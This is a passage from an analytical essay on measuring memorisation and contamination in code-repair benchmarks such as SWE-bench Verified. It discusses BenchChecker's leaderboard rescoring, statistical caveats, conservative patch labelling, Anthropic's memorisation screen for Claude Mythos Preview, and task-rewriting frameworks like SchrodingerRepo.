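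If the similarity scores are inconclusive, BenchChecker inserts the corresponding code from the cutoff version into the buggy program in place of the patch and runs the task's tests. A pass indicates that the later code contains an equivalent fix. The tests help with fixes that programmers have since rewritten. In a check on such cases, BenchChecker recognised 77% by similarity alone and another 11% by running the tests, and missed the remaining 12%. The substitution can fail even when the fix is there, because newer code often depends on variables or functions that the buggy version lacks.

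Most fixes in SWE-bench Verified predate the leading models' cutoffs, so even a typical "clean" task is older than the model. Its fix was public for years, but later edits removed or rewrote the code before the cutoff. Such edits also explain why the clean subset grows from 128 tasks for Claude 3 to 174 for Claude 4, even though the developer of a newer model can collect everything that was available for an older one.

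### Validation on a known corpus

Wu and colleagues tested both stages together on StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2, using The Stack v2 as the record of the models' training data. The combined stages had an AUC of around 0.9, while scores based on token probabilities were close to chance. The table gives some of the StarCoder2 results.

| Benchmark | AUC | Exposed tasks flagged | Unexposed tasks flagged |
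|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.945 | 97.9% | 9.0% |
| BugSwarm | 0.934 | 95.4% | 8.7% |
| BugsInPy | 0.919 | 89.3% | 5.5% |
| Defects4J | 0.850 | 74.6% | 4.6% |
| GrowingBugs | 0.838 | 75.3% | 7.8% |

On Defects4J, BenchChecker misses about a quarter of the exposed tasks. Of Stage II's misses, 87% are fixes that are absent from the cutoff version but remain elsewhere in the corpus, for example in an old fork. Such copies are more common in Java. The other misses are fixes that programmers heavily reorganised. In a Defects4J task from the Jackson data library, they moved a security check into a new class and left only a call to it in the original place, so the similarity search found the call but not the check.

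The results for the other two models are less reliable because both are older than The Stack v2. Both were trained on code from the original Stack, according to *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) and *CodeGen2* (Nijkamp, Hayashi and colleagues, 2023). *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that its repositories were downloaded between November 2021 and June 2022. The two models add little to the test of Stage II anyway, because Stage II uses only a date and so gives the same answers for all three models.

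Even the StarCoder2 result comes from a favourable test. Lozhkov and colleagues collected mainly the latest version of each project, and Stage II examines almost the same version. A high AUC shows that the software can recognise a patch in a snapshot (a copy of the code at one moment), but the developers of closed models may not have collected their data as snapshots.

### Rescoring the leaderboards

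Wu and colleagues applied BenchChecker to 159 leaderboard submissions, 123 on SWE-bench Verified and 36 on the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench. They compared the resolve rate on the full benchmark with that on the clean subset. For each model's best Verified submission, the relative drop shrinks from 42.5% for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed, released in 2025. They conclude that newer models generalise better and depend less on memorisation.

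The 5.2% drop is the smallest among six models from 2025. The other five have drops of 8.7% to 14.7%, including 10.3% for GPT-5, the newest. The table shows eight of the fifteen models.

| Model and release | All 500 tasks | Clean subset | Relative drop | Drop in points | Relative drop at equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 9.5 | 33% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 13.9 | 24% |
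| Claude 3.5, June 2024 | 62.8% | 51.8% | 17.6% | 11.0 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 42.0% | 26.4% | 37.2% | 15.6 | 32% |
| Claude 3.7, February 2025 | 63.2% | 53.9% | 14.7% | 9.3 | 10% |
| o3, April 2025 | 68.2% | 58.9% | 13.7% | 9.3 | 9% |
| Doubao-Seed, May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% | 7.4 | 6% |

(The last two columns follow from the paper's counts. The final column takes the clean subset's resolve rate in each difficulty band and applies it to the full benchmark's mix of bands.)

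Much of the trend comes from expressing the drop as a percentage of the score. GPT-4 lost 9.5 points and o3 lost 9.3, but GPT-4's relative drop is three times as large because it started from a lower score, 22.4%. The relative drop follows the score more closely than the release date. DeepSeek-V3 came out six months after Claude 3.5, but it solved fewer tasks and had about twice the relative drop.

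Some decline remains if the comparison uses odds (the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks), which depend less on the starting score. GPT-4's odds were about 2.4 times as high on flagged tasks as on clean ones, and the 2025 models' odds were 1.4 to 1.8 times as high. This decline is much gentler than the fall from 42.5% to 5.2%, and it could also reflect better scaffolds, since the best submission for each model came from a different system.

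The drops were larger on harder tasks. OpenAI's reviewers had estimated how long each Verified task would take an experienced programmer. On tasks of one to four hours, the top ten submissions fell by 20% to 29% in relative terms. On tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, the changes ranged from a 2.1% rise to a 3.4% fall. On the Java tasks, the average drop was about 40% for medium tasks and 20% for easy ones. Wu and colleagues infer that models rely more on memorisation as bugs get harder. This is plausible, since recall can help more on tasks a model would otherwise fail, but the evidence comes from only a few hard tasks.

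### One leaderboard row in detail

TRAE, a scaffold running Doubao-Seed, had the highest score on the Verified leaderboard. It solved 394 of the 500 tasks, including 130 of the 174 clean ones (74.7%) and 264 of the 326 flagged ones (81.0%). Comparing the clean score with the full benchmark score would understate the difference between the two groups, because the full benchmark includes the clean tasks.

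This gap of 6.3 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.8. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 10% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to +14 points, so TRAE's result is compatible with both no difference and a fairly large one.

The difficulty bands are smaller still.

| Estimated time | Flagged tasks solved | Clean tasks solved | Gap |
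|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 121 of 137 (88%) | 48 of 57 (84%) | +4 points |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 132 of 170 (78%) | 73 of 91 (80%) | −3 points |
| 1 to 4 hours | 10 of 17 (59%) | 9 of 25 (36%) | +23 points |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | — |

The 23-point gap on the one-to-four-hour tasks is only about 1.5 standard errors. The agreement among the ten top submissions doesn't make the evidence much stronger, because they all attempted the same 42 tasks and eight share the same 25 clean ones. If the 17 flagged tasks happen to be easier, every submission will show a drop.

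TRAE has the smallest overall gap among the recent models. Other models' gaps are harder to attribute to chance, at about 2.4 standard errors for GPT-5 and 3.1 for GPT-4. Something other than chance probably explains the difference between the two groups of tasks, but it need not be memorisation.

The Java benchmark is too small to settle the matter. Its largest drop, 55.9% for Llama 4, depends on a clean subset in which the model solved 4 of 58 tasks. Even on Verified, a study would need roughly 680 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like TRAE's, but the whole benchmark has only 500.

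### Clean tasks are harder

BenchChecker doesn't assign tasks to the two groups at random. In TRAE's row, tasks of one to four hours make up 14% of the clean subset but only 5% of the flagged tasks. Stage II's matching rule may partly explain this difference. It flags a task by similarity only if every block of the patch has survived. A large patch has more blocks that someone could later rewrite, and large patches tend to belong to harder tasks. Frequently rewritten code may also be more complicated.

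Weighting the clean results by the benchmark's normal mix of difficulty shrinks TRAE's drop from 5.2% to 1.6%, but GPT-4's only from 42.5% to 33%. Among tasks estimated to take 15 to 60 minutes, GPT-4 still solved 19% of the flagged ones and 7% of the clean ones, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors. The estimated time therefore explains little of GPT-4's drop, although tasks in the same band can still differ in patch size, project or clarity of the issue.

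A better comparison would pair similar tasks before anyone looks at the results. Yang, Qin and colleagues did this in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) to re-examine the finding that models are unusually good at naming the right file for Verified issues. They matched each benchmark task with a bug fix from the same project that was not in SWE-bench. The two fixes had to be merged within a year of each other, change nearly the same number of files, and have issues of similar length. They dropped any pair in which either issue named the right file.

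In the 100 remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 included a correct file in its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the other fixes, a gap of 10 points (95% interval −3 to +23). DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a gap of 7 points (95% interval −7 to +21). The other fixes were also public before GPT-4.1's cutoff, so the comparison tests for an advantage specific to benchmark tasks, not for the effect of exposure in general.

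The same design would suit BenchChecker's groups. An evaluator could pair each clean task with a flagged task from the same project that has a similar date and patch size. Matching makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer tasks, so the intervals would probably be wide here as well.

### Exposure that a snapshot misses

Stage II checks one version of the code for a fix, but a model can learn the fix from the pull request, the issue thread or the project's earlier versions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that BenchChecker doesn't cover issue descriptions and discussions, and that it can miss a patch removed before the cutoff. For example, a pull request that fixed a Django bug in 2019 still shows the patch even if a programmer has since rewritten the code.

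Developers increasingly train code models on the history of projects. *StarCoder*'s training data already included GitHub issues and Git commits. *Seed-Coder* (2025), the report that Wu and colleagues cite for TRAE's model, describes pretraining on 74 million commits from 140,000 well-maintained repositories. In each training example, the model receives a commit message, a list of the project's directories and several relevant files, and must predict which files changed and how. This is close to a benchmark task paired with its answer. If TRAE's model was trained on these data and nobody removed the benchmark's fixes, its training could have included the fixes for both clean and flagged tasks.

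Exposure in the clean group makes the gap smaller. If e_F and e_C are the exposed shares of the flagged and clean tasks, and the two groups are equally difficult and have the same recall uplift, the expected gap is

gap = (e_F − e_C) · u

Suppose exposure raises the chance of solving a task by 20 points. If the model saw 95% of the flagged tasks and none of the clean ones, the gap would be 19 points. If it also saw 60% of the clean ones, the gap would be 7 points, close to TRAE's 6.3. A small gap can therefore mean that memorisation hardly helps, or that it helps on both groups. The trend across model generations is ambiguous too, because if newer models trained on more commits and pull requests, their drops could shrink even if recall did not fall.

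A repository's Git history also contains many copies of each fix. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) traced 2,229 fixes from the original SWE-bench through later versions of the same files. The median fix appeared in 18 later versions on the main branch and 24 across all branches. Main-branch medians for individual repositories ranged from 10 for Django to 44 for Matplotlib. Within a year, half of the fixes had appeared in at least 8 later versions. If someone rewrote a fix before the cutoff, a model trained on every version could have been trained on that fix many times, but Stage II would find no trace of it at the cutoff. Chopra didn't measure whether the copies affect benchmark scores.

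Stage II can also be wrong in the other direction, because a fix in the public repository may not have reached the training data. The model's developer may have filtered it out, and Stage I can't detect the removal of one patch if the rest of the repository was kept. Filters that remove near-identical files could have the same effect if developers applied them to whole histories. Chopra ran a widely used one over every version of each file in ten mature projects, and it kept the current version of only 40% of the files. The surviving version could predate the fix, or contain a fix that has since disappeared. Chopra knows of no published training set that uses the filter this way.

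For models trained on full commit histories, Wu and colleagues suggest skipping Stage II and excluding every task from a repository that Stage I detects. This would cover most of the exposure that a snapshot misses. But Stage I detected all the repositories behind SWE-bench Verified in every closed model they analysed, so the stricter rule would leave no tasks for evaluating those models.

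## Labelling suspected recall conservatively

Repository history may show that nearly every fix in a benchmark was available for training, which leaves the evaluator without a usable clean subset. The evaluator can instead examine each patch the model writes and judge whether the model probably remembered the fix. Many patches will be hard to judge, so the evaluator needs a rule for the doubtful ones.

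Conservative labelling means deciding doubtful cases against the claim the evaluator wants to make. Labelling errors then tend to weaken the claim, so a claim that the results still support is easier to believe. The cautious label depends on the claim, so two evaluators making different claims can both be right to label the same patch in opposite ways.

| Claim | Patch of doubtful correctness | Patch that may be remembered |
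|---|---|---|
| The model can repair at least this share of the bugs | Failure | Remembered, so a failure |
| The new method beats the baseline | Failure for the new method, success for the baseline | Remembered for the new method, not for the baseline |
| The model has memorised part of the benchmark | Makes little difference | Not remembered |

### Deciding whether a patch is correct

A patch that passes the tests is only plausible, so somebody has to read it before calling it correct. Ideally, two people separately compare it with the issue and the developer patch, without knowing which method produced it. The patch counts as correct only if both accept it. OpenAI applied a similarly strict rule to tasks when it built SWE-bench Verified.

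Suppose two raters read 100 plausible patches. Both accept 70, both reject 15, and they disagree about the other 15. The conservative count is 70 correct patches and the generous count is 85. Raters can also agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater accepted as many patches as they actually did but chose them at random. If one rater accepted 78 patches, the other accepted 77, and they agreed on 85% of all patches, p_o is 0.85, p_e is 0.65 and κ is 0.57. Much of the observed agreement would be expected by chance because both raters accept most patches.

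Patches that nobody examined also need a rule. SWE-Bench+ reports two different resolve rates, apparently because of how it treats such patches.

Counting every doubtful patch as a failure isn't necessarily conservative when comparing two methods. Suppose the raters accept 70 of the new method's patches and doubt 15, and accept 62 of the baseline's and doubt 12. If all doubtful patches count as failures, the new method leads by 70 to 62. If the new method's doubtful patches count as failures and the baseline's count as successes, the new method trails by 70 to 74. Few published leads would remain under such a harsh rule. Treating both methods alike is usually fair if the raters don't know which method wrote each patch, but the harsher count shows how much the result depends on the doubtful cases.

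Some repair researchers avoid human judgement by counting only patches that match the developers' patch in syntax or compile to the same program. This rule would reject correct patches such as Grosse's equally sound version of the Django username fix, but it always accepts a developer patch that a model has recited. If one model works out 40 correct fixes and half happen to match the developers', it scores 20, while a model that recites 40 fixes scores 40. Human raters may have a milder form of the same bias, because a patch that looks like the reference answer is easier to accept. An evaluator should therefore label correctness and suspected recall separately.

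### Memorisation as a hypothesis test

Suspected recall is harder to label than correctness because there is no reference answer to check the label against. Kong, in *Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, compared models' patches with the developers' and found that more than 78% of the corrected bugs had a patch identical to the reference answer. Kong's research treats the label as the outcome of a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the model has not memorised the fix. The evaluator picks an event E that would rarely happen if H₀ were true:

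P(E | H₀) ≤ α

where α is a small number such as 0.05. If E happens, the evaluator rejects H₀ and labels the fix as potentially memorised.

Researchers have used two such events. The first is a correct patch that exactly matches the developer patch. On Defects4J, 78.83% of GPT-3.5's correct patches and 87.42% of CodeLlama-7b's were exact matches, though both models are now old. The second is when the model writes the original fix even though researchers have changed the buggy code so heavily that it should no longer do so. GPT-3.5 did this for 81.82% of bugs and CodeLlama-7b for 88.24%.

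Without memorisation, an exact match is unlikely only for some bugs. If the fix is to change `<` to `<=`, most programmers who find the bug will write the same line as the developers. If the fix adds ten lines with a new helper function, a model is very unlikely to match it exactly without having memorised it. The percentages also cover only correct patches, and when there is one natural way to fix a bug, a correct patch will usually match. As with a recall probe, the 78.83% is hard to interpret without the match rate for similar bugs outside the model's training data, which is why the researchers also used the newer GitBug-Java.

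Many older detection methods fail the same requirement. The researchers found that most of them had an AUC below 0.5 on repair tasks, which is worse than guessing. They argued that the events these methods rely on may not be rare without memorisation.

Under a null hypothesis of no memorisation, a patch that gives no clear evidence is labelled "not memorised". This default is cautious for someone who accuses a model of memorisation, but wrong for someone who claims that a score does not depend on recall. The person making that claim should presume recall and look for evidence against it. Such evidence is hard to find for a public fix, since even an unusual patch could draw on a remembered file name. The practical substitute is to flag patches on much weaker evidence than an accusation would need.

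*PatchBench* (2026) shows how the same figures can support one claim but not another. It examines SEC-bench, a benchmark of security vulnerabilities with a pass rate of 97.3%, and scores each patch by its textual similarity to the developers' patch. The estimated memorised share was 11% when models saw only the vulnerable code and its immediate surroundings and could not run anything, and 25% when agents worked in the whole repository.

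The increase may come from better information rather than memory. An agent can read the project's helper functions, copy its conventions and correct mistakes after running the code, all of which can bring a patch written without recall closer to the developers'. The 25% is the figure to use when arguing that most SEC-bench passes don't depend on recall. But the increase shouldn't count as evidence that agents recall more fixes than models working alone until a comparison on unseen vulnerabilities shows that better information doesn't fully explain it.

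### Anthropic's screen for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published one of the most detailed memorisation screens by a model developer, covering SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. It claimed that memorisation did not explain Claude Mythos Preview's improvement over Claude Opus 4.6. The screen needs only the models' patches and the repository developers' patches, so an outsider could run a similar one on API-only models.

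An auditor, itself a Claude model, compares each patch with the developer patch and gives it a memorisation probability from 0 to 1. It looks for signs such as word-for-word code where other solutions exist, or distinctive comments that match the developer patch. It is instructed to ignore overlap that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule-based check flags patches that copy a substantial amount of comment text.

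Anthropic runs both detectors on every attempt by three models, the two above and a Claude Sonnet model listed in the card as Sonnet 4.5 in one place and Sonnet 4.6 elsewhere. If either detector flags any attempt by any of the models, Anthropic removes the task for all three. Because no single threshold is clearly right, Anthropic repeats the scoring at thresholds across the auditor's whole range. A threshold of 1 keeps every task, and lower thresholds remove tasks on weaker suspicion.

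Anthropic's reference threshold is 0.7, which removes 8–15% of each benchmark and narrows Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The lead stays substantial at every threshold that leaves at least about 30 tasks. With fewer tasks, the results are too noisy to interpret.

The share of tasks removed is not an estimate of how many fixes the models remembered. If each model made five attempts per task, every task had 15 attempts that could be flagged. If the screen wrongly flagged 1% of attempts, independently of each other, it would remove 14% of the tasks even if no model remembered anything. A real memory may also make no difference to the result. On one task, Mythos Preview derived, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the developer patch and reproduced that patch's exact helper functions. The screen should flag the model's patch, although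 the model might have passed without the memory.

How much the lead narrows is more informative. If removing a share f of the tasks narrows the lead by d points, the lead on the removed tasks is d/f points larger than the lead on the rest. On the benchmark with the largest narrowing, 3.5 points, Mythos Preview's lead was therefore 23 points larger on the removed tasks if the screen removed 15% of all tasks, and 44 points larger if it removed 8%. Anthropic accepts that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks, which the older models didn't solve. Selection could also contribute. A patch that resembles the developers' usually passes, so tasks flagged because of Mythos Preview will mostly be tasks it solved.

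The any-model rule can increase Mythos Preview's lead over older models. Anthropic calls the rule conservative against Mythos Preview because it also removes tasks that the older models may have memorised, but that reasoning is doubtful. Suppose that Mythos Preview solves 470 of 500 tasks and Opus 4.6 solves 404, a lead of 66 tasks or 13.2 points. If the screen removes 40 tasks that both models solve, the lead is still 66 tasks, but out of 460, so it grows to 14.3 points. Removing tasks that only Opus 4.6 remembered would help Mythos Preview even more. The rule is valuable because it gives all the models the same tasks, but it isn't a worst case for Mythos Preview.

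A stricter method is to keep every task in the total and count each suspicious pass as a failure. If the screen catches every pass that depended on recall, the share of all tasks still counted as passes cannot exceed g, the resolve rate without exposure. Anthropic does something similar on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, by marking an answer wrong if the model retrieved it from a source that discusses the exam.

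The published SWE-bench figures are enough to calculate the worst case at the 0.7 threshold. This case assumes that Mythos Preview passed every flagged task from memory, and leaves Opus 4.6's score unchanged. The last two columns use the lowest and highest shares of tasks removed.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Smallest lead after removal | Worst case, 8% flagged | Worst case, 15% flagged |
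|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 | 5.1 | −1.9 |
| Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

(Leads are in percentage points.)

Mythos Preview would still lead on Pro even if it could not have solved any of the flagged tasks without recall. Under that assumption, which is very unlikely to be true, it might lose its leads on Verified and Multilingual. The Pro result is therefore the best support of the three for Anthropic's claim, provided the auditor detects most of the recall.

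### A simulated model that only remembers

*anthropic-error*, a short simulation by the GitHub user kmdupr33, challenges the screen. The simulated Opus solves about 80% of 500 tasks. The simulated Mythos solves the same tasks plus half of the ones Opus fails, and those extra tasks have higher memorisation scores for Mythos than for Opus. The whole 10-point gain therefore represents recall. But when the program filters out suspicious tasks, Mythos keeps nearly all of its lead at every threshold.

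The program filters each model by its own scores, which can distort comparisons between models. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, Opus solves 80 and Mythos solves the same 80 plus another 10 from memory, and the auditor catches all ten. Removing them from Mythos's results alone leaves it with 80 out of 90, or 88.9%, while Opus still has 80 out of 100. Mythos appears to lead by 8.9 points because the ten tasks still count against Opus, although both models solve the same tasks among the other 90. If the evaluator removes the ten tasks for both models, each scores 88.9%.

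The simulated auditor is far less accurate than that. It gives Opus's attempts random scores between 0.05 and 0.9. Mythos's attempts get the same scores, except that each remembered fix gets an extra 0.1 to 0.65, with the total capped at 0.9. The table gives the average results under these settings, first with kmdupr33's filter and then with the same set of tasks for both models.

| Threshold | Share of tasks kept in the common set | Lead, each model filtered by its own scores | Lead on the common set |
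|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.8 | 84% | 9.5 points | 5.3 points |
| 0.7 | 72% | 9.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 49% | 9.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.4 | 38% | 9.1 points | 1.8 points |

Anthropic describes the common-set procedure. It says in the text that it removes a task if any model's attempt is flagged, and its chart caption describes tasks filtered by the scores "according to any of the models". The objection is right about separate filtering, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have done that.

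In the corrected simulation, a model whose entire advantage is recall still leads by 4.5 points on the common set at a threshold of 0.7, because the auditor gives many remembered fixes only middling scores. A lead at one threshold is therefore weak evidence of better repair ability. The trend across thresholds is more informative. In the simulation the lead keeps shrinking as the filter gets stricter, whereas Anthropic reports a substantial lead across the whole range. This is good evidence against the joint hypothesis that recall explains the entire lead and that the auditor usually gives remembered fixes higher scores than other fixes.

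### Recall that the auditor misses

The sweep can only reveal recall that raises the auditor's scores. If the simulated auditor scored recalled fixes the same as other patches, the filter would remove tasks with recalled fixes no faster than other tasks, and the lead on the common set would stay at 10 points at every threshold. A flat curve could therefore mean either that the model recalled no fixes or that its recall didn't raise the auditor's scores.

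An auditor that misses only some of the remembered fixes is harder to recognise. If it misses half of them and scores the rest as before, the simulated lead falls from 10 points to 7.3 at a threshold of 0.7 and to 6.1 at 0.4. The lead never falls below about 5.3, although all of it is recall. The drop to 7.3 is 27% of the lead, about the same proportion as a 3.5-point narrowing of Mythos Preview's lead on Verified. The simulation's settings are invented, so it doesn't estimate how much Mythos Preview remembered, but it shows that a lead can narrow moderately even when a lot of recall goes undetected.

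The screen can miss memorised short fixes, because a remembered patch and a reasoned one may look alike. One example is the two-line patch for django-11099, which Gemini 3 Flash recited when OpenAI tested it. An auditor told to ignore overlap that any competent programmer would produce should give that patch a low score, since many programmers would write the same two lines. The instruction is reasonable, because without it the screen would flag nearly every small correct fix. A Claude auditor may also have memorised some of the same solutions as the models it checks, and could rate them as more obvious than they are.

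Conservative labelling can also miss partial memories. A model that remembers which file the developers changed can write the rest of the patch in its own way. A remembered parameter name may also attract little suspicion in an otherwise ordinary patch. OpenAI found its evidence on django-14725 in GPT-5.2's reasoning, and an auditor that sees only the model's patch and the developers' patch would miss that evidence.

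A model can also retain what a piece of code does without reproducing its text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* compares two versions of Olmo-3-32B, one from before and one from after a training stage that included the target code. The researchers gave both versions the opening lines of Python functions, which state the name and inputs, and measured how closely the completed functions matched the originals in text and in behaviour. They found clear evidence that the exposed version had memorised functional logic that textual comparisons miss. Comparing against an unexposed version gives much stronger evidence than a similarity score for a single model, but it requires access that an API doesn't provide.

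Evidence from outside the screen can help assess hidden recall. Anthropic cites gains on internal benchmarks that no training corpus contains, but it doesn't report those scores in its discussion of the screen, so readers can't compare the gains with those on public benchmarks.

Anthropic used a different method on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web. It ran Mythos Preview without search tools or extended reasoning, and the model still got 24.0% of the answers right. Some of those replies were long and contained deduction. Among replies of at most 5,000 tokens, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorisation. Treating every short correct answer as remembered is conservative when the claim is that memory contributes little.

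An evaluator could try the same with a repair benchmark by asking for a patch from the issue alone, without the repository or room to reason, and labelling every pass as remembered. Those labels would include easy bugs that the model can fix without recalling the patch. They would also miss patches that the model recalls only when it sees the surrounding code, so the count wouldn't be a true upper bound on an agent's recall.

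### Screens in later releases

Later announcements contain less detail. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic stated that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held when those problems were excluded. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* complains that Anthropic neither identified the flagged problems nor gave the filtered score, and concludes that Opus 4.7's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 64.3% to 58.6%, is not real.

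The complaint is fair, but the conclusion is too strong. Opus 4.7's lead of 5.7 points on 731 tasks is about 42 tasks. If the screen flagged more than 42 tasks that Opus 4.7 solved, counting them all as failures would erase the lead. But GPT-5.5 may have remembered fixes too, so a fair comparison would put its patches through the same screen. Anthropic's April screen covered only Claude models, so it supports comparisons among them but not with a competitor's model. R&D World marked the SWE-bench Pro row "Memorization concern" in its table comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. The warning is sensible, but it gives readers no way to adjust either score.

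Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, and refers readers to the April card for its memorisation screening. The June card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports 95.5% and 80.3% for Mythos 5, and also refers readers to the April card. Neither card gives new screening results, and the April results don't show how much the newer models memorised, because memorisation varies between models. The April and May cards describe SWE-bench Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage", although the April screen had found signs of memorisation there. The June card is more cautious and changes "no" to "reduced".

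A developer could make such a screen much more useful by publishing each task's highest memorisation score and each model's results on that task. Readers could then remove the suspicious tasks for every model or count them as failures for one, depending on their own claim. Publishing the patches as well would let outsiders check whether a different auditor flags the same tasks.

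## Rewriting the task so that memory helps less

An evaluator can test for recall by transforming tasks, keeping the bug but changing details that a model might recognise. The evaluator runs the same model on the original and transformed versions and compares the scores. If the model relied on recognising the original, it should score lower on the transformed version.

The score can also fall because the new version is harder. Let h be the amount by which rewriting lowers g, the resolve rate without exposure, and let u′ be the recall uplift that remains afterwards. The drop is then

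D = h + e·(u − u′)

Only the second term comes from lost recall, and it can understate the original effect of recall, e·u, because some recall may survive the rewrite. For example, changing the names throughout Django would not alter the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$` in the username validators, so a model that had memorised the fix could still recognise the pattern and replace `$` with `\Z`.

### Defects4J-Trans

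Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalizability of LLMs in Automated Program Repair*, built Defects4J-Trans from the Defects4J bugs that lie within a single function. Their tool applied five changes to each function, one after another:

- It gave variables new names, which a small code model suggested so that they would look natural.
- It turned `for` loops into `while` loops and vice versa.
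- It replaced `switch` statements with series of `if` statements.
- It inserted up to three pieces of dead code, such as `if (false) {...}`, which never run.
- It negated conditions twice, so that `if (x > 0)` became `if (!(!(x > 0)))`.

The researchers checked that each program still behaved as before, both by hand and with Defects4J's compilation and test scripts. They report 438 bugs in the dataset, while Wu, Chen and colleagues report 483.

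Li and colleagues tested 11 open models with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters, giving each model 200 attempts per bug. The average number of correct fixes fell from 78 to 40 after the rewriting. Some of that fall comes from the rewriting itself, because many patches edited the dead code or the double negations instead of the bug. Programmers rarely write such code, so a model with no memory of Defects4J could also fail on it.

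Another experiment by Li and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. Adding the original bug reports to the prompts raised the average number of correct fixes on the rewritten code from 32 to 68 for four of the models. The same models had averaged 75 on the original code without the reports. A bug report explains what is wrong, which would help any programmer, but it is also public text that may have appeared next to the fix in the training data, so it could help a model recall the fix. The researchers didn't test the original code with the reports, so we don't know how much the explanations alone helped.

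Defects4J-Trans has been public since October 2024, so newer models may have trained on the rewritten versions as well.

### Four levels of disguise

*Schrödinger's Code Repository*, the source of the earlier study in which experts revealed issues piece by piece, presents a framework called SchrodingerRepo. The framework generates a new version of a SWE-bench Verified task from a random seed when the evaluation starts, instead of using a fixed set of rewritten tasks. It has four levels, which an evaluator can use separately or together.

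At Level 1, one language model paraphrases and reorders the text of the issue, and a second checks that no requirement was lost. An engineer then reviews the result.

Level 2 renames the project's files, modules, classes, functions and variables. It splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently, so Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` becomes `Ledger` in other names too. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same. The files on disk don't change, because a translator between the agent and the repository converts everything the agent reads into the new names and converts the agent's commands and edits back. Because the renaming is reversible, the benchmark's usual tests can grade the final patch.

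Level 3 changes the order of functions, classes and methods within a file. Some definitions need others to come first, so the program works out these dependencies and picks a random order that respects them.

In Level 4, a model rewrites the code around the bug in a different form without fixing the bug. To save computation, the researchers applied Levels 3 and 4 only to the files or code regions that the developer patch touches.

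For Levels 3 and 4, SchrodingerRepo keeps a rewritten repository only if the regression tests still pass and the fail-to-pass tests still fail. The second condition ensures that the rewriting hasn't fixed the bug. For each level, reviewers also compared 100 random tasks with the originals and confirmed that they posed the same problem with equivalent information. These checks are sensible, but they don't test whether the rewritten task is as easy to read as the original.

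### Which changes lower the score

The researchers ran three models on all 500 Verified tasks in the mini-swe-agent scaffold and averaged the results over three differently seeded versions of each task. The table gives the resolve rates.

| Version of the task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Level 1, issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
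| Level 2, names changed | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Level 3, definitions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Level 4, code rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four levels | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

With all four levels, the scores fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. A smaller drop on the other 200 tasks would be evidence of recall, but they didn't run that comparison.

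New names cause most of the drop in scores. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, they account for the whole drop, since adding the other three levels doesn't lower the score further. Levels 3 and 4 have smaller effects, partly because they change only a few files, whereas the new names appear throughout the repository.

Rewording the issue has almost no effect. This is weak evidence against recall, because a paraphrase still describes the same bug. A model that has memorised Django's username fix would probably reproduce it however the complaint about trailing line breaks was worded.

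New names can slow an agent down. For example, on the task django-11999, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with new ones, and submitted the same patch both times. Django generates a `get_FOO_display()` method for certain fields, and the bug is that it overwrites a method of that name the programmer has already written. With the original names, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` under `django/db/models/`, found the faulty line and saw that it needed a check for an existing method. With the new names, the corresponding code was `render_%s_label` in a folder called `storage_engine`. The agent listed directories, searched source and test files, read configuration and built a small reproduction of the bug before it was sure.

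Finding the right code also accounts for most of the extra work on other tasks. For the two models whose actions the researchers analysed in detail, 82% and 84% of the extra actions were navigating, searching, reading and small trial runs, rather than editing or testing.

The experiment allowed at most 250 actions per task, and the agent on django-11999 finished only 33 short of the limit. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's average rose from 46 actions to 100. Some of its failures may therefore be tasks it would have solved with more actions. An evaluator could check this by raising the limit or by counting how many failed runs reached it.

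### A control with newer tasks

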